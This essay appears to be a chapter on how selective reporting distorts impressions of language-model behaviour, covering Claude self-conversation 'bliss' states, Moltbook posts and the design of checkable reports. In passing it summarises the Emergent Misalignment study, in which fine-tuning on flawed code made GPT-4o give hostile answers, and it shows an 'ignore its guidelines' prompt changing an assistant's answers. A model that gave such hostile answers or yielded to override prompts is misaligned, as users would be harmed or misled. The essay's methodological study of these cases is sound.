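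The card includes word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% and "love" in 95%. The card also prints striking excerpts, but the counts cover all 200 conversations, so they can't be the result of leaving out dull ones.

Even in a complete count, one unusual conversation can distort an average. The spiral emoji appeared an average of 15 times per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, so the other 199 must have averaged about 1.4. The share of conversations with at least one spiral, 16.5%, is a better guide to how common it was.

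The rate of spiritual talk depended heavily on the setting. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other by then, but had not reached the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or role, it reached that stage within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. Anthropic also screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an intermediate version of the model. The model expressed extreme happiness or joy in 1,787 of them. One group of joyful exchanges about consciousness made up 3.87% of those, or about 69 conversations, which is one in 3,600 of all those screened. The screening would have missed calmer talk about consciousness, but it suggests that ordinary users rarely saw anything like the excerpts in the card.

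Conversation length explains some of the difference. Each copy's message becomes part of the other's prompt, so a theme can build on itself much as it did in Ines's ferry story, with nobody choosing the passages. Suppose each turn has a 5% chance of moving a conversation to spiritual themes, and no conversation leaves them. Then 30% of conversations would reach them within seven turns and 79% within thirty. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who wrote the earlier paper on underclaiming, describes a similar progression in which the models discuss a subject until it reaches a natural end, express gratitude for the discussion, and then slide into bliss. Bowman calls this the default outcome, especially for Opus, but says a prompt can steer the models elsewhere.

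Anthropic later repeated the experiment on seven models, with 200 conversations each. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page summarizing these results from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Opus 4, at about 35% of conversations. Someone could quote either this figure or the earlier 90% to 100% for the same model. The earlier figure included every conversation that explored consciousness or the models' own existence, while the later one seems to count each conversation only under its main topic. The instructions had also changed.

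The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onwards. About 57% to 66% of the conversations between copies of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 shrank to single emoji. About 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation, so self-reference continued after the mystical endings disappeared. The 30-turn format may have produced this new theme, because the copies had to keep replying after saying goodbye.

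Assistants can also settle into states that aren't mystical. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations between copies of various models, from five open-ended starting prompts. One pair ended up repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale", about climbing gyms. Each model's final state was roughly the same across the five prompts, though five conversations are too few to estimate a rate. People share the Sanskrit more eagerly than loops like this one, which may affect what language models are known for.

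### Why the assistant is poor evidence about its base model

Anthropic writes that the bliss state emerged without intentional training for it. Training can produce habits that its designers didn't plan, so this doesn't show that the state was already in the base model. If developers reward warm, curious and agreeable replies, two copies of the model might praise each other's insights more with every turn, even if nobody ever rewarded a reply about the cosmos.

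Šekrst's counts show that a short period of further training can greatly change how often a model writes as an AI. OLMo 2 first learned from about four trillion tokens of general text. In a collection that Šekrst used as a stand-in for that text, the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example dialogues used to turn the model into an assistant, which contain about 0.65 billion tokens, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. Before training on these dialogues, the model wrote in the first person as an AI in 1.8% of continuations. Afterward, given the same prompts, it did so in 31.1%. The share was 33.8% in the finished assistant and fell to 5.2% when Šekrst removed the chat template.

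The assistant talks about being an AI nearly twenty times as often as the base model does, so a person who saw only the assistant's outputs would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the base model often talks about this too.

Later training can also turn an occasional theme into a dominant one. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares 50 completions from a base model with 50 from its assistant version for each of eight underspecified requests, such as "Think of a food". The assistant's answers covered fewer topics for all eight. If open conversation narrows in the same way, a subject that a base model brings up occasionally could become one that its assistant brings up almost always.

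It is no safer to infer an assistant's behavior from its base model's, because the base model may produce prophecies under a suitable heading that the assistant would refuse or interrupt. To find out where the bliss state came from, researchers would have to give both versions of a model the same opening messages, with the conversation written as a plain script for the base version, and count the themes in each version's output. Anthropic hasn't released the base version of Claude Opus 4, but researchers could make this comparison with open models that have their own attractors.

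### Reruns and complete logs

Jessica Taylor tried the prophecies on a different model, Claude Opus, giving it the entries up to 2022, asking for more quotations from 2023 onwards, and then repeatedly telling it to continue. The new entries described a hive mind that absorbs humanity, a movement devoted to the void, and an informational worm that infects superintelligences across galaxies. One entry was written in Claude's voice. Eventually the model refused to continue.

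Taylor printed this run from beginning to end, with the most interesting parts in bold, and doesn't describe choosing among branches. The run is therefore fair evidence that similar material can appear without Janus picking each passage. It can't show that Claude Opus tends towards prophecy, because Taylor supplied Janus's list and asked for more of the same. One run is also too few to estimate a rate, and readers can't tell whether Taylor discarded others.

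The word "Mu", a Zen non-answer that also names the imaginary machine on Janus's page, turned up in Taylor's run, although Janus's entries about Mu are dated after 2022 and so fell outside Taylor's prompt. This doesn't show that two models converged on the same being, because programmers have joked about Mu for decades and Claude may have seen the prophecies page in training. Claude Opus 4, a later model, also wrote the word during one of Anthropic's safety tests, which didn't involve the prophecies. The likeliest explanation is that the models picked up the same Zen vocabulary from their training text.

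A better test would keep the format and change the quotations. Someone could build a list of the same length about roads and railways, also running from antiquity to 2022, and generate 100 continuations from each list. If voids and hive minds also appeared in continuations of the railway list, the prophecies prompt could not be their only source. Removing one theme at a time from Janus's list would show which quotations most affected the motif counts.

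On the Infinite Backrooms website, the artist Andy Ayrey has published hundreds of full conversations between copies of Claude and other models. Most people know the project from a few passages, especially those about a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture. Those passages are genuine, so the models could produce them. But nobody seems to have counted and published how many of the conversations mention the religion, or even how many are spiritual, although the logs are public.

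A random sample of 100 logs would give a rough answer. If none mentioned the religion, it would probably appear in less than about 3% of the archive's logs. The result would describe only the archive, though, because Ayrey chose the instructions that started the conversations, and a reader can't be sure that every conversation went online.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network meant only for AI agents, assistants that can act independently on a person's behalf. Typical posts were much duller than the screenshots that made it famous, which showed agents founding a religion or asking whether they really had experiences.

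*Let There Be Claws* (2026) groups posts from a dataset of 20,040 by topic. The largest topic, with 644 posts, is Chinese-language discussion of AI, whose typical words include "hello everyone" and "I am". Another 291 posts are greetings from newly arrived assistants. The ten largest topics also include formulaic commands for creating the site's digital tokens and messages confirming an agent's identity for a trading platform. The title "Help my dream come true - uwu queen" appears on 413 posts, about 2% of the total.

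How researchers treat such copies affects every percentage they report. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) uses another snapshot, with 44,376 posts, of which 5,237 are labeled "technology". The researchers removed 269 exact duplicates from the technology posts before analyzing them. This is sensible for studying what agents discuss, but a visitor to the site would have seen the duplicates.

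Votes then bring a small part of this material to the top. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, about 260 times as many per post as the rest. A journalist who sorted the site by votes and took screenshots would have missed almost everything the agents posted.

Still, the people taking screenshots did not simply invent the agents' interest in selfhood, which also appeared in posts about science. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) examines 357 posts on science and their 2,526 replies. The most prominent topics were the agents' own memory, learning and reflections, and these drew comparatively more comments than posts on human culture.

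The answer also depends on what counts as self-reference. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) measures how common each theme is by the share of messages that contain related keywords, and one of its themes is identity and the self. If the keywords include "identity", an agent verifying its identity for a trading platform account would count the same as one asking whether it has a soul. An assistant that introduces itself as an assistant is also referring to itself, as people do when they join a forum.

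None of these studies seems to have compared the posts that people shared elsewhere with a random sample from the site, though this would be fairly easy. Coders could take 200 widely shared posts and 200 random ones, hide the vote counts, and mark every post that discusses the writer's own consciousness. They still wouldn't see the prompts, so they wouldn't know whether a person had told an agent what to post.

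### The choice of questions

Even a complete count describes only the prompts that somebody chose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave some hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for the main results. On 48 other questions, which the researchers had preregistered (fixed before testing the model on them), the rate was about 6%.

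Both figures support the paper's main finding, because the original GPT-4o almost never answered this way. But a newspaper that quoted only the 20% would be reporting the rate for questions that the researchers had picked as typical of the model. Selecting questions more than tripled the rate, even though both figures include every answer.

The answers from Šekrst's assistant changed much more with small changes in wording. Asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers. Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. Asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with riverside walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25. A curator could use any one of these prompts, keep every answer, and honestly report that at least three quarters of them agreed.

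Using many prompts helps, but the average can hide differences between them. A motif with an overall rate of 9% across ten prompts might appear 9% of the time under each, or 90% of the time under one and never under the rest. Kwon and Zou checked for this by splitting their 36 openings in half. The two halves gave similar results when both contained the same styles of opening, but results differed between styles. Article-style openings led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more mathematics and programming. Using only article-style openings would have made the models seem to write about health unusually often.

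Researchers should choose all their prompts before they see any output and report how often the motif appears in the outputs for each prompt. For claims about what users see, researchers should draw the prompts at random from real use, as Anthropic did when it screened users' conversations. Prompts written to bring out a motif are still useful for learning whether the model can produce it.

### What a checkable report contains

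Most of the disputes in these cases would have been shorter if the published text had come with a few more facts. A report that others can check states the prompt, the model and its settings, the denominator, the selection rule and the edits, and it tells readers where to find the rejected outputs. This takes less space than one might expect. Ines could have printed the following under her ferry story, with the model's name added:

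> A base model wrote this at temperature 1, from the opening printed above. An earlier prompt had produced a timetable, and some runs at lower temperatures, which I didn't count, kept producing the same weary clerk. I generated twelve passages and kept the strangest, then three times generated four continuations and kept the strangest. I cut a line about a vending machine and moved the best sentence to the end. All 24 passages are on our website.

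The admission about the uncounted runs is worth including because, without it, readers would take 24 as the total and the record would omit the lower temperatures, which influenced what she did next. The order of the choices also matters, because choosing at every step allows far more selection than readers would infer from the number of passages.

Other people can use the exact prompt and settings to repeat the experiment only while the model is available. OpenAI has withdrawn code-davinci-002 from general use, so most readers of *I Am Code* couldn't rerun its prompts even if the editors published them all. The rejected poems would still be informative, which is why the rejected outputs are the most valuable part of the report when a model may disappear.

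Readers also have to trust that the archive is complete. A curator can make this easier by announcing the prompt and the number of runs before starting, and by having the program save every output automatically. Ines could not then forget to include the weary clerk. A reader more interested in ticket offices than in unreal ferries could also count how many of the same passages mention refunds.
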